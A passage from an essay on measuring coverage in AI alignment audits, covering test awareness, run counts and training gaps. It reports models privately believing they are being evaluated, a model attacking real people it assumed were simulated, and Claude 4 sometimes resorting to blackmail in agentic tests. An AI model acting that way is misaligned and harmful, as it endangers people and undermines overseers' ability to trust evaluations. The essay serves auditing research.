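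These numbers include only suspicions that the target put into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated Claude Opus 4.6's activations into text during an audit and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The five cases among 900 audits may therefore be an undercount. Lim and Neo also tested only coding agents, and none of their targets was a Claude model.

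More realistic audits can also cover fewer of the situations that matter. Recorded sessions contain situations that people have already put a model in, but auditors often want to test rare or dangerous situations before anyone encounters them. A continuation audit can steer an ordinary session toward such a situation, but the auditor has to invent more as the session departs further from the original.

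Test awareness casts more doubt on clean results than on failures. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the AISI incident in simulation. Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned, without a valid basis, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It had reasoned the same way in the original incident, where the people were real. A model that misbehaves because it thinks nothing is at stake can make the same mistake in actual use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model appears to believe the setting is simulated.

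For clean results, an auditor could use a stricter rule, counting a scenario as covered only if at least one run shows no sign of test awareness. In an evaluation like AISI's, about 40 of every 1,000 runs would qualify. The rule may be too strict, since a model can consider whether it is being tested and then dismiss the idea, but it would show how much of the coverage depends on runs that do show such signs.

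### What an empty cell still shows

Most of these objections concern what an auditor can conclude from a covered unit. An uncovered unit is easier to interpret in asked coverage, where it means the audit has no direct evidence about that situation. In elicited coverage, a unit can also be uncovered because the target behaved well.

A scenario can count as covered even when the auditor has learned little about it. After one clean run, the auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, only that the target misbehaves in more than 95% of runs. Ten clean runs lower this limit to 26%, and 59 lower it to 5%. Publishing the number of runs for each scenario is therefore more useful than marking it as covered, because readers can see which scenarios have no runs and which have only a few.

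Gaps can matter a great deal. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all the training meant to make it harmless used chats in which the model had no tools. In tests where it had tools and could act on its own, it sometimes resorted to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues now think that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. Adding tools to the training conversations substantially reduced the misbehavior, even though the users' requests did not require tools. This gap was in training rather than in an audit, but the same kind of table could have revealed it, because the column for conversations with tools would have been almost empty.

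Groce and colleagues caution that even this modest use of coverage assumes that testers could often have caught the bugs they missed if their tests had covered certain code, and nobody knows how often that is true. A researcher could investigate the same question for audits by collecting known incidents of misconduct and checking whether earlier audits of the same model had left the matching cell empty.
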